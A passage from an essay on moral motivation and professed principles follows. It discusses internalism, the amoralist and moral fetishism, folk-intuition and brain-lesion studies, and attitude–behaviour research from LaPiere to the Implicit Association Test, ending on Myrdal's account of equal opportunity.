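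The condition in Smith's version must mean something more than "moved by one's moral judgments", or that version becomes true by definition. Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, doubt that anyone can specify the condition properly. It would have to exclude every state that can stop a moral judgment from motivating a person, such as depression, apathy or compulsion, and no other states.

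### The amoralist

Externalists also describe a person who makes moral judgments and reasons clearly but does not care. David Brink made this "amoralist" central to the debate in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). An amoralist Inge would grant that hiring her nephew wrongs the stranger and would explain why, but she would feel no more reluctance than if she had noticed that the stranger was left-handed. If such a person is even conceivable, moral judgments do not necessarily motivate the people who make them.

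Internalists usually answer that the amoralist either lacks moral concepts or is not speaking sincerely. Hare thought that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas", meaning roughly "what others call wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who feigns remorse and tells the judge that what he did was "wrong", hoping for a lighter sentence. But Brink insisted that an amoralist may be thinking of real moral demands, not just conventional ones. Suppose everyone in Inge's trade approves of hiring relatives. She concludes that they are all mistaken and argues the point well, but still does not care. She cannot mean "what others call wrong", because nobody around her calls it wrong.

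Smith compared the amoralist with someone blind from birth who wears a device that lets him feel the surface properties of objects through his skin. The blind man applies colour words as reliably as anyone else, but people can reasonably disagree about whether he has colour concepts. An externalist therefore cannot prove that the amoralist has moral concepts just by showing that she uses moral words correctly. The comparison does not prove that she lacks them either. The blind man lacks an experience that colour words seem to be about, and the two sides dispute whether motivation has the same connection to the word "wrong".

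### Changing one's moral mind

Smith also had an argument that does not depend on whether anyone can imagine an amoralist. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) restates it with the example of a voter who has always voted for the libertarians and thought it right to do so. A friend persuades her that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now want to vote for them, and something must explain why her motivation follows her judgment so reliably.

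An internalist can say that the voter's new judgment itself gave her the new motive. An externalist has to explain the motive by a desire she already had. Her old wish to vote libertarian can't explain it, because that wish would only move her to keep voting libertarian. Smith thought the only remaining candidate was a general desire to do whatever is right.

Philosophers call this a desire to do what is right *de dicto*, and contrast it with a desire *de re*. Someone who says "I want a sloop" may want some sloop or other, or may want a particular sloop in the harbour. Similarly, a person may want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, or may want to do a particular thing, such as ease a friend's pain, which she also believes is right.

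Smith objected that the general desire to do what is right is a poor motive. He imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right and wants to do what is right. Smith called this sort of motive "a fetish or moral vice". He argued that good people care directly about justice, equality and the people they love. If he is right, externalists can explain why good people's motives follow their judgments only by misdescribing what motivates them.

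David Copp replied that the man can want to do right and also love his wife directly. He added that good people may be disposed to want whatever they judge to be right, without having a general desire to do right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defended something close to the motive that Smith had attacked. On her account, a good person wants to be moral, which includes being honest, fair, kind and considerate. This desire helps her go from judging that she ought to comfort someone to wanting to comfort them. She need not think "this is the right thing to do" while she acts, and her desire to comfort them can later continue without the desire to be moral.

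Lillehammer noticed that nobody changes their mind in Smith's example of the wife and the stranger. He described a man who has always thought that morality requires little of him, then comes to believe that it requires him to give up everything he has, perhaps even his life. Nobody would call this man a fetishist if, at first, only a wish to do right moved him. The general desire to do right can also help people whose values stay the same. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets a charming man at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because it would hurt her husband, but for the moment she does not care about his feelings. Only her standing wish to do right keeps her faithful. In Lillehammer's harshest case, a father finds out that his son is a murderer and goes to the police, although his son will die in the gas chamber as a result and would have escaped if the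 father had said nothing. It would be strange to demand that a good father also want his son's death for its own sake.

Inge resembles the tempted wife more than the husband in Smith's example. She loves her nephew and hardly knows the stranger, so direct concern for them will always favour her nephew. A general wish to be fair may be the only moral motive that can counter this. If Smith's charge were sound, that wish would be a vice, even though it is the motive people most need to follow a principle of equal opportunity.

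Lillehammer then argued that Smith's own view invites the charge of fetishism. On Smith's version of internalism, someone who comes to believe that morality requires atrocities is irrational unless that belief moves her. Being moved by one's moral judgments, however bad they are, looks like a fetish too. Lillehammer proposed that a judgment must move a rational person only when she has good reason to do what it recommends. This would explain why good people reliably act on their judgments, while allowing others to be unmoved without being irrational. These replies rebut Smith's argument against externalism, but they do not show that internalism is false.

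### When empty words become a matter of definition

Suppose Inge says that hiring relatives is wrong, and then hires one without any reluctance. An externalist can say that she believes it and doesn't care, which allows for believers like Mill's Christians. An unconditional internalist has to say that she never judged it wrong and that her words were empty. But that follows only because internalists define "judgment" so that only someone who is moved can make one, so calling her words empty just repeats that she was unmoved.

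It is also hard to see what could then count against internalism. If a speaker shows no motivation, the internalist denies that she was sincere or understood what she said. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Motivational Internalism*, a review of a collection of essays, reports that Nick Zangwill compared an internalist strategy to a first-year student's insistence that everyone is selfish deep down. In the same collection, Jesse Prinz argued for treating internalism as a psychological claim and testing it. This would be partly a return to Hume. Eggers points out in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* that Hume seems to have been observing human psychology, whereas his modern successors usually make a claim about the concept of a moral judgment.

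A test of internalism needs a way to identify moral judgments without looking at motivation. An observer could ask whether Inge applies the word "wrong" to new cases without prompting, gives reasons, notices when she has been inconsistent and sometimes disagrees with her friends. If people who do all this are almost always moved, internalism gains support as a claim about human beings. Anyone who says Inge is professing an attitude she does not hold should likewise find evidence of what she thinks besides her failure to act.

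Finding that Inge has some motivation would not do much to clear her, either. Internalists require only a little motivation, and a principle is barely operative if it gives her a moment's discomfort at each hiring but never changes her decision.

### What do ordinary speakers think?

Internalists and externalists both say that ordinary usage supports them, so philosophers began to ask people who had no theory to defend. Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for their money and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but does not care. Of the students, 85% said that John really understands this. Björnsson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people online, and only 48% agreed. Björnsson's team also thought the question was a poor test, because understanding that something is wrong may differ from believing it, and because Nichols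 never explicitly says that John has no motivation at all.

In the study's main scenario, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the one on the left, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Anna classifies not taking it as "morally wrong", but she has no impulse to take it and tells the cashier that she does not care which she gets. She gains nothing by choosing the other phone, so self-interest cannot be outweighing a weak moral motive. The researchers varied the reason for her indifference. In one variant, she had some moral motivation, but her preference for another colour outweighed it. Between 33 and 88 people answered each question.

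| Anna's state | "Understands" that it is wrong | "Believes" that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She struggles, then picks the colour she prefers | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| The story gives no reason for her indifference | 55% | 36% |
| She calls wrong only what most others call wrong | 51% | 45% |

Most people credited Anna with a moral belief if she struggled and lost. They were less willing if she felt nothing, unless the story gave a familiar explanation such as a crisis. Some of the differences between neighbouring cases could be due to chance. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that moral judgments come with motivation, and make exceptions when something has blocked that motivation.

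The bottom row of the table shows a direct test of Hare's idea. People were as likely to say that Anna "believes" it is wrong when she merely copied others' usage as when she lacked empathy. But when asked whether she "herself thinks" it wrong, only 20% said yes if she copied others, compared with 49% if she lacked empathy. People may therefore say "she believes it is wrong" of someone who only knows what others think. Björnsson and colleagues conclude that a majority probably have an internalist idea of moral belief, which is rather strong given that people split 46% to 54% in the main scenario.

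Strandberg and Björklund, who also worked on that study, had earlier found nearly the opposite. They asked 176 people, almost all students, about Anna, who watches a television programme on famine and is not motivated at all to give money. Asked whether Anna could think she is morally required to give, 133 said yes. This rose to 139 when she was described as mentally healthy, and also when she was described as deeply depressed. On Smith's version of internalism, the healthy Anna should have seemed much harder to accept than the depressed one. Most people said no only when Anna was described as a psychopath, by 101 to 74. The wording probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies, since people grant that something *could* be so more easily than that it is so.

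Specialists are no more united. In a survey of 102 metaethicists, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 towards externalism. Smith once thought that philosophers who rejected his analysis of moral concepts must be wrong about the concepts they themselves used. He now allows that everyday moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined. When two of Inge's colleagues agree that she "doesn't really believe in equal opportunity", one may mean that she doesn't hold the view and the other that she holds it but doesn't act on it.

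### Patients who judge but do not act

Some people seem to lose moral motivation but keep their moral judgments after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain that helps generate social emotions. *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (Jasser, 2017) describes a patient known as EVR, whose reasoning remained intact. He needed two hours to get ready for work, spent some whole days shaving and washing his hair, and could not keep a job. In a gambling test with four card decks, healthy players learn to avoid the two decks that offer large wins but even larger losses, while patients like EVR keep choosing them.

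In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies called patients with ventromedial frontal damage "walking counterexamples" to internalism. She argued that they make ordinary moral judgments but are not moved by them, and that any version of internalism weak enough to be consistent with their case is too weak to be interesting. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), she proposed that people need this region to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them. On her account, the region also connects moral thinking to the brain's systems for emotion and motivation, so damage in adulthood breaks the connection but leaves the beliefs in place. She compared these patients with people whose hippocampus is damaged, who cannot form new memories of facts and events but still remember their earlier lives. If she is right, moral beliefs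 move most people because of how human brains happen to be wired.

Roskies's argument requires that the patients judge normally but lack motivation, and critics have questioned both. Michael Cholbi suggested that the patients only reason from suppositions, such as "if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them". Roskies replied that nobody can use that sentence to answer "Is it wrong to sell people?" without also accepting that enslaving them is wrong, and the patients answer such questions the same way everyone else does. Cholbi also doubted the patients' reports about their own beliefs, because they have trouble reading other people. Roskies answered that their trouble is with other people's emotions, and that they pass the standard tests for understanding that others can have false beliefs.

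But some of their judgments are abnormal. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, found that six patients gave unusually utilitarian answers to certain moral dilemmas. A later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), reports that patients typically answer moral dilemmas normally unless these involve seriously injuring someone with one's own hands. They also give too little weight to whether a person meant to do harm. Roskies can still rely on the many questions they answer normally, but she cannot assume that the injury affects only motivation. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, suggests that the patients form weaker judgments about what they should do and that these motivate them less, as an internalist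 would expect. Testing this would require a measure of a judgment's strength that does not rely on motivation.

Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, measured how hard patients would work for somebody else. They compared 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 15 patients who had brain damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their full strength and earn between two and ten. The credits became money for the participant on half the trials and for an anonymous person on the other half. The patients with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as the comparison groups did, but roughly a quarter less for the anonymous person.

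These patients still made an effort for a stranger, though a quarter less, so an internalist can say that their moral motivation was weak but present. The study is limited evidence about internalism because nobody asked the patients whether they thought they ought to squeeze. The effect also depended on the site of the injury. Damage near the midline was associated with less effort for others, while damage further to the side was associated with relatively more.

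Jasser raises a different objection, that patients like EVR neglect their own interests as well as other people's. She thinks they have trouble acting on norms of every kind, including prudential ones, and so are not clear counterexamples to a claim about morality. The handle experiment counts somewhat against her, since the patients in it worked normally for their own rewards. But squeezing a handle for a few seconds is much easier than keeping a job. Together, the studies give good evidence that injury can weaken the connection between moral judgment and motivation, but much poorer evidence that anyone has kept their moral judgment and entirely lost the motivation to act on it.

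### From verdicts to principles

Internalism concerns verdicts about what to do, such as "I ought to hire the stranger". The principle "Everyone should have an equal opportunity" mentions no applicant and no act. Inge could be moved by every verdict she reaches and still not act on her principle, because she never concludes that she ought to hire the stranger. She may avoid thinking about the stranger's claim, or decide that family firms are an exception. So even if internalism is true, a general principle may not move the people who profess it.

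Immanuel Kant gave general principles a much larger part in motivation. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that to act from duty is to act out of respect for the moral law, and that reason itself produces this respect. He described a man who used to help people out of sympathy. Grief has made the man indifferent to other people's troubles, but he overcomes his indifference and helps because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's conduct had moral worth only then. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, notes that Smith's charge has become a popular argument against this view of moral worth. Kant doubted that experience could ever show with certainty that a person had acted from duty alone, because people may act from self-love while believing they act from duty. His theory therefore explains how a principle could move Inge, but gives us no way to check whether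 it did.

Bernard Williams disliked the idea that principles should underlie everything a good person does. He said that a man who rescues his wife rather than a stranger has "one thought too many" if his motivating thought is that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. If Williams is right, people can act well with no principle in mind, and we can infer little about someone's character from their failure to mention one. But in his example, affection and morality favor the same act. A manager choosing between a nephew and a stranger for a job owes the stranger a fair hearing, which requires thinking about more than the family tie.

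Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral thought depends on principles at all. His view, particularism, rests on the claim that a consideration can favour an act in one case but be irrelevant, or even count against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if he turns out to have stolen it from a library. Any principle about returning what one borrows would need an exception for this case, and Dancy saw no reason to think that the list of exceptions ever ends. On this view, "hire on merit" is at best a reminder of what often matters. Someone who departs from it may be judging the case well, and their mistake may have been to profess the principle without qualification.

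Inge could say the same when she is only being partial. Brad Hooker objected that people could not rely on a committed particularist because they could not tell in advance what the particularist would count as a reason. A job applicant has good reason to prefer a manager who has committed to following a rule, even a crude one.

Allan Gibbard, a non-cognitivist, had another explanation of why people depart from principles they profess. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he separated accepting a norm from being in its grip. Accepting a norm means, roughly, being ready to endorse it in open discussion and having some tendency to follow it. A person is in the grip of a norm when it controls what they do, whether or not they would endorse it. Gibbard's example was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another man what they believed were increasingly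 severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 went on to the highest level, many of them visibly distressed. Gibbard thought they accepted that continuing was wrong but were in the grip of norms of cooperation and obedience.

Inge may likewise accept equal opportunity but be overcome by family loyalty. Her principle would then be more than verbal cover, though only if she has some tendency to follow it, and a tendency that is always overridden is hard to detect. Milgram's results suggest looking for it where the opposing pressure is weaker. When he seated each volunteer with two assistants who posed as fellow volunteers and refused to continue, only 4 of 40 volunteers went on to the end.

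## How to test whether a principle does any work

To test whether Inge's principle is operative, we can ask whether she would judge or act differently if she did not accept it. If she would still hire the stranger because her trade expects open competition, her belief in equal opportunity makes no difference to that hire.

Researchers cannot watch Inge make the same choice both with and without the principle, so they compare similar groups of people, or one person's answers to cases that differ in a single respect. They can swap who benefits, increase what the person must give up, remove observers, present new cases, show people their own inconsistency, or change how far people accept the principle. Any of these tests can miss a principle's effect if another motive would lead to the same action. Suppose Inge hires on merit out of conviction but would also do it for fear of a lawsuit. Without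 the conviction, she would still hire the stranger out of fear, so researchers could detect the conviction's effect only in a case where she had no lawsuit to fear.

### Swapping who benefits

If people judge an act by a principle alone, it should not matter whose side gains. To test this, a researcher can tell some people that their own side did the act and tell others that their opponents did it. It also helps to vary, separately, whether the act breaks the principle. Suppose a mayor fills a post at the town hall. In one version she holds the open competition that the rules require, and in the other she skips it and appoints someone she knows. The figures below are invented.

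| Share who object (invented figures) | Mayor from their own party | Mayor from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the rules | 5% | 25% |
| She breaks the rules | 30% | 70% |
| Added by the violation | 25 points | 45 points |

Breaking the rules adds 25 points against people's own mayor and 45 points against the other party's, so people apply the principle to both but more strictly to opponents. Even when the mayor has done nothing wrong, there is a 20-point gap between the parties. A researcher who asked only about the violation would find 30% against people's own mayor and 70% against the other party's, and might conclude that people care about the party and not the rule.

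Among people who would have accepted a lawful appointment, the violation turns about 26% against their own party's mayor and 60% against the other party's, assuming that it wins nobody over. Comparing how many times objections multiply makes people look stricter with their own side, since objections rise sixfold against their own mayor and less than threefold against the other, but this is mostly because so few objected to their own mayor to begin with.

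Because these are group averages, the 25 points could come from a quarter of the respondents who always apply the rule, while everyone else ignores it. People might also object to the waste of public money rather than to the closed competition. Testing for this requires another version with the same waste but no breach. Some of the double standard may be reasonable, for instance if the other party's mayors have a record of such breaches.

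### Costs and observers

Researchers can measure how strongly a principle motivates people, relative to their other motives, by increasing the sacrifice an act requires, but only if they compare people who hold the principle with people who reject it. When the act requires almost no sacrifice, both groups may do it, and when it would ruin them, neither will. Any effect of the principle should be easiest to see between these extremes.

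Research on attitudes gives this some support. Schultz and Oskamp (1996), in *Effort as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, proposed that attitudes predict recycling better when it takes more effort, and found support for this among students in a demanding recycling programme. Guagnano, Stern and Dietz (1995), in *Influences on Attitude-Behavior Relationships*, interviewed 257 people, 26% of whom had been given a bin for kerbside collection, and found that having a bin directly affected recycling. People with a convenient bin may recycle regardless of their views on the environment.

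However, a pooled analysis of 466 results found that attitudes predicted difficult acts less well. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, suggest that acts such as having an abortion also depend on money, time off work and a clinic within reach. The two findings are compatible if recycling is moderately difficult, so that the effort deters the indifferent but not the committed. Testing whether people will accept a burden also doesn't show why they accept it. Inge, for example, might put up with a family quarrel over the stranger because she already wanted a quarrel.

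Removing observers is a better way to catch people who profess a principle for show. In a 1937 study, the psychologist Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between their attitudes and how much they cheated. For *Littering* (1981), Cialdini and Baumann put campaign fliers on voters' windscreens and watched who threw them on the ground. Voters were more likely to keep a flier for the candidate they voted for, so an act like this can reveal a preference without an interview.

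People who behave worse in private may be pretending to hold a principle, or they may hold it but forget it when no observer is there to remind them. Some researchers have put a mirror in the room to make participants more aware of themselves, expecting them to act more in line with their attitudes. If a private reminder improves Inge's conduct as much as an audience does, forgetfulness is a better explanation than pretence.

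### New cases and exposed inconsistencies

A general principle covers cases that nobody had in mind when they adopted it. Managers in Inge's trade may agree about job advertisements but have no custom for choosing whose child gets a summer internship. If equal opportunity guides Inge, someone who knows she holds this principle should predict her view of internships better than someone who knows only her friends' opinions and whom she likes.

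A failed prediction is hard to interpret because Inge may not have noticed that an internship is an opportunity, or she may hold a narrower principle. A researcher should therefore ask her to state the limits of her principle before showing her any cases. A successful prediction may also mislead, since sympathy for outsiders could produce both her principle and her verdicts, so the cases should include some outsiders whom she will find hard to like.

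You can also test a principle by showing someone two of her own verdicts side by side. Suppose that last year she called it a disgrace when a competitor hired his niece, and this year she defends hiring her own nephew. She can change her mind about the nephew, take back what she said about the niece, abandon the principle, or point to a difference between the cases. Changing her mind about the nephew is the best evidence that the principle influences her, because she has to give up something she wants. She could also become consistent by taking back her old remark about the competitor, but that would require no such sacrifice.

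People also dislike looking inconsistent, and may revise a verdict just to end an awkward conversation. A researcher can partly correct for this by returning some weeks later with a different pair of cases and letting people answer anonymously. Even then, the test measures a principle's effect after someone has drawn attention to it, which may be far greater than its effect otherwise.

### Changing acceptance by experiment

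The most direct test is to change whether people accept the principle. Researchers can randomly assign half the participants to read a case for equal opportunity and the other half to read about something unrelated. They then check that the first group accepts the principle more than the second, and compare how the two groups judge applicants. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, whereas people who already believe in equal opportunity may differ from everyone else in upbringing, schooling and friends.

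Psychologists long assumed that a change in attitude would carry over into behaviour. Leon Festinger was among the few to question this, in a 1964 article. An essay on a principle may change only what people say, perhaps because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to hear. It may also affect more than readers' attitudes to the principle. If it describes a gifted applicant whom an employer rejected, readers may favour the next outsider out of pity. A second essay that arouses the same pity without mentioning the principle would help to separate the two effects.

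A finding of no effect can be just as misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the essay persuades one reader in ten, and that accepting the principle changes one hiring decision in five. Hiring on merit then rises by only two percentage points. If about half the managers hire on merit anyway, a researcher would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to detect that rise reliably. We can learn very little about whether the principle works from a study of 200 people that finds no effect.

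### LaPiere's letters and Wicker's review

Research on attitudes and behaviour began with a simpler comparison between what people say and what they do. In the early 1930s, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused to serve them. Six months later he wrote to ask each establishment whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 (92%) said no.

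LaPiere published the result in 1934, and it became the standard example of a gap between words and deeds. Unlike typical hypocrites, the owners behaved better than they said they would. The result is also weak evidence about any individual because, as the psychologist Ronald Dillehay pointed out, the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. About half the establishments never replied. The letter also asked about an imagined group, whereas the clerk had two polite people at the desk.

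A 2012 study found a similar pattern. Bed and breakfasts more often declined or ignored emailed honeymoon requests from men with male partners than from men with female partners. When the researchers telephoned a different sample, every bed and breakfast accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. Turning someone away seems to be harder in conversation than in writing.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that most readers have misunderstood LaPiere. He took an attitude to be a tendency to act, and he was criticizing the use of questionnaires to measure it. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes his complaint that the attitudes researchers record are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". On this reading, LaPiere, like Ross, thought that attitudes drive action and that what people say can be a poor guide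 to their attitudes.

The psychologist Allan Wicker drew a more radical conclusion in 1969. According to a textbook by Frymier, he reviewed 42 studies, on subjects from race relations to breastfeeding. The correlations he reported between attitudes and conduct were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero, though a few were as high as 0.60. A correlation measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. If attitudes and conduct both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that someone in the upper half on attitude has about a 60% chance of being in the upper half on conduct, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

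Wicker found little evidence that people have stable underlying attitudes which influence both what they say and what they do. If he was right, this is as much a problem for Ross as for the people who profess principles. Ross could say that attitudes rather than principles move people to act, but Wicker doubted that people had such attitudes.

### Matching the attitude to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied that researchers had been using mismatched measures of attitude and behaviour. Every act has a target, an action, a context and a time. "I believe in equal opportunity" specifies none of these precisely, while hiring a nephew at this firm in March specifies all four. Their review of the research, *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), found strong relations only where the two measures shared at least the same target and action.

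People's attitudes to a specific act correlate more strongly with that act than their general attitudes do. Ajzen and colleagues report an analysis of eight studies that varied only how closely the measure of attitude matched the measure of behavior. The average correlation with a single act was 0.54 for attitudes to that act and 0.13 for general attitudes. In one study of pregnant women, attitudes to breastfeeding correlated 0.67 with how the women fed their babies during the first six weeks.

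This answers Wicker's objection to attitudes, but it doesn't help general principles much. If Inge's feelings about hiring this nephew predict whether she hires him and her view of equal opportunity does not, a sceptic about principles can accept both results. A very specific attitude may also be little more than a decision she has nearly made. A defender of the general principle has to show that it predicts equally general behaviour.

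### Adding up many acts

Two people may support a church equally strongly, but one gives money while the other has none to spare and organises the picnic. The psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in 1931 that people with the same attitude may express it in quite different acts. A general attitude should therefore predict a pattern of conduct better than it predicts any one act. In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people which of 100 religious acts they performed. Attitudes to religion typically predicted single acts poorly, but correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total number of acts a person performed.

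That study relied on what people said they did. Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, observed behavior directly. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town and, over the next eight months, gave them various opportunities to act on them. Attitude had an average correlation of 0.29 with a single act and a correlation of 0.62 with an index combining the acts. With only 44 people, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 0.8. Kallgren and Wood (1986), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Attitude-Behavior Consistency*, built a similar index from people's willingness to sign and circulate petitions and the number of weeks they recycled.

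The rise follows from simple algebra. Suppose there are k acts, each of which correlates r with the attitude and ρ with every other act. Put all the acts on the same scale, with a variance of 1, and add them up. The attitude's covariance with the total is kr (taking the attitude's variance as 1 too), and the variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)ρ. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the correlation between the attitude and the total:

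r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The documentation for *composite_r_scalar*, a function in the statistics package psychmeta, gives the same formula, arranged differently. With r = 0.3, ρ = 0.15 and k = 14, the top is 1.12 and the bottom is 1.72, so the correlation is about 0.65. The table below keeps r at 0.3 and varies ρ and k.

| Number of acts (k) | Acts weakly related (ρ = 0.15) | Acts closely related (ρ = 0.5) |
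|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Each act depends partly on accidents, such as whether someone was at home when the petition came round. These accidents tend to cancel out over many acts, while the influence of the attitude accumulates. If the acts are closely related for some reason other than the attitude, adding more of them helps much less, because that other influence accumulates too.

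The formula doesn't make any single act more predictable. The stranger who applies to Inge's firm faces one decision, for which the correlation is still 0.3. Her professed principle would better predict how she fills the next 14 posts overall, which matters to a trade union or a regulator but is of little use to him.

A high correlation between a principle and behavior also does not show that the principle caused the behavior. In a 1982 study, John Sivacek and William Crano asked students about a proposed exam that they would have to pass to graduate. Students' opinions of the exam correlated with single acts, such as signing a petition against it, at 0.24 to 0.42 among the third it would affect least and at 0.60 to 0.74 among the third it would affect most. A student who opposes an exam on principle and would also have to take it may be acting only out of self-interest. Swapping who benefits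 would help separate the two motives, for example by asking the same students about an exam that only future students would take.

In their 1976 review, *Attitudes and behavior*, Howard Schuman and Michael Johnson judged the correlations between attitudes and behaviour large enough to show that important causes were at work, but too small for attitudes to substitute for observing behaviour.

### Measurement error and respectable answers

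A weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. According to a standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and a single act, as a sign of someone's general conduct, has a reliability of only 0.2. The observed correlation would then be 0.28, about what Weigel and Newman found for single acts.

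Improving the questionnaire alone will not fix this. Festinger describes a study by Melvin De Fleur and Frank Westie, who measured the attitudes of 250 students towards Black people. Scores taken five weeks apart correlated almost perfectly, at 0.96. Yet according to Ajzen and colleagues, the attitudes did not predict whether students would agree to be photographed with a Black person of the opposite sex. The problem was probably that the study tested only one, rather unusual act. However, a stable score isn't necessarily honest, since a person can give the same false answer twice.

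People may give false answers because some opinions are more respectable than others. This is a particular problem for a principle like equal opportunity. If nearly everyone endorses it, their answers hardly vary and so cannot predict differences in conduct, even if the principle moves many of them to act. A researcher can get more variation by asking what people would give up for the principle or where they would make exceptions.

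Psychologists have also tried to get around answers that people give because they sound respectable. They disguised the purpose of their questions, measured sweating and heart rate, and, in the "bogus pipeline", convinced participants that a machine could detect their real attitudes. Ajzen and colleagues report that many of the bodily measures seemed to pick up arousal rather than approval or disapproval. In the few early studies that compared them, plain questions predicted behaviour better than disguised ones.

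The best-known later attempt is the Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998. Participants use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as they can. In one round, for example, "flower" shares a key with "good" and "insect" shares a key with "bad", and the other round reverses the pairing. Someone who is faster in the first round presumably associates flowers with good things. In a test about race, faces replace the flowers and insects. Many researchers hoped that these tests would reveal attitudes that people conceal or do not know they have.

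Implicit tests have been disappointing predictors of behaviour. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, report average correlations with behaviour and similar outcomes of 0.27 in one pooled analysis and 0.14 in another. Adding such a test to ordinary questions improved prediction by only 1 to 5%. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023) compared four such tests on 250 outcomes and found average correlations between about 0.03 and 0.10. *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior*, a study of a Swiss referendum, found that an implicit measure correctly classified 57.0% of decided voters, while asking people where they stood between left and right correctly classified 73.9%.

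Meissner and colleagues give several reasons. Participants can simplify the easier round by sorting everything as pleasant or unpleasant and ignoring the other categories, and how much they do this may have nothing to do with their attitudes. The test also measures liking, though wanting may matter more to action, and it usually leaves out the situation in which a person will act. Matching the test to that situation might improve it, as similar matching improved questionnaires.

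*Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* found that two of the implicit attitude tests, on race and on hair, predicted a little that explicit questions had missed, with a standardised effect of 0.12. This effect is too small to justify telling Inge that her reaction times reveal her real attitude and that her principle is a cover for it.

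## Equal opportunity: the general principle and the particular policy

Gunnar Myrdal, the economist on whose work Ross drew, thought that people usually hold several conflicting attitudes, whereas researchers who look for the real attitude behind a professed principle assume that there is only one. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), he argued that white Americans sincerely believed in equality and also held the prejudices that led them to violate it. His theory is the main rival to the view that such principles only hide people's real attitudes, because he thought that the principles influenced even the people who violated them.

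### Two levels of valuation in one person

Myrdal contrasted beliefs with "valuations", his word for ideas about how things ought to be. Valuations can be general, concerning all human beings, or specific, concerning only Black people, women or a single acquaintance. Most Americans shared general valuations that he named the "American Creed", including liberty, equality, justice and fair opportunity for everybody. Their specific valuations grew out of motives and influences such as economic and sexual jealousy, the wish to conform, group prejudice and habit.

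The two kinds conflict within individuals as well as between them. Myrdal gave the example of a poor white person in a backward part of the Deep South who wants to deny Black people their civil rights. He thought even this person believed in the Creed, was honestly devoted to the Golden Rule, and acted on both to some extent. Conversely, few liberals in New England were free of race prejudice, though they usually kept it out of mind. Black Americans had eagerly adopted the Creed but usually shared some of the majority's prejudice against them.

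If conduct is a compromise between valuations, one cannot infer a person's "real" attitude from what they do. Inge, for example, may have hired her nephew out of family loyalty but advertised the job and given the stranger a proper interview out of fairness. Myrdal distrusted the word "attitude" because it suggested something solid. He and Ross agreed that scholars should state their value premises openly. But an adviser who follows Ross and looks for the attitude behind a minister's speech may expect the minister's valuations to be more unified than they are.

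### How people live with the contradiction

Myrdal thought people attend to one level of valuation at a time, usually the one that suits the occasion. A factory owner can applaud a speech about equal opportunity on the Fourth of July and think only about his customers' prejudices when he hires a clerk the following week. In *Discrimination and the American Creed*, the sociologist Robert Merton likewise described people who affirm principles on ceremonial occasions but act against them in daily life.

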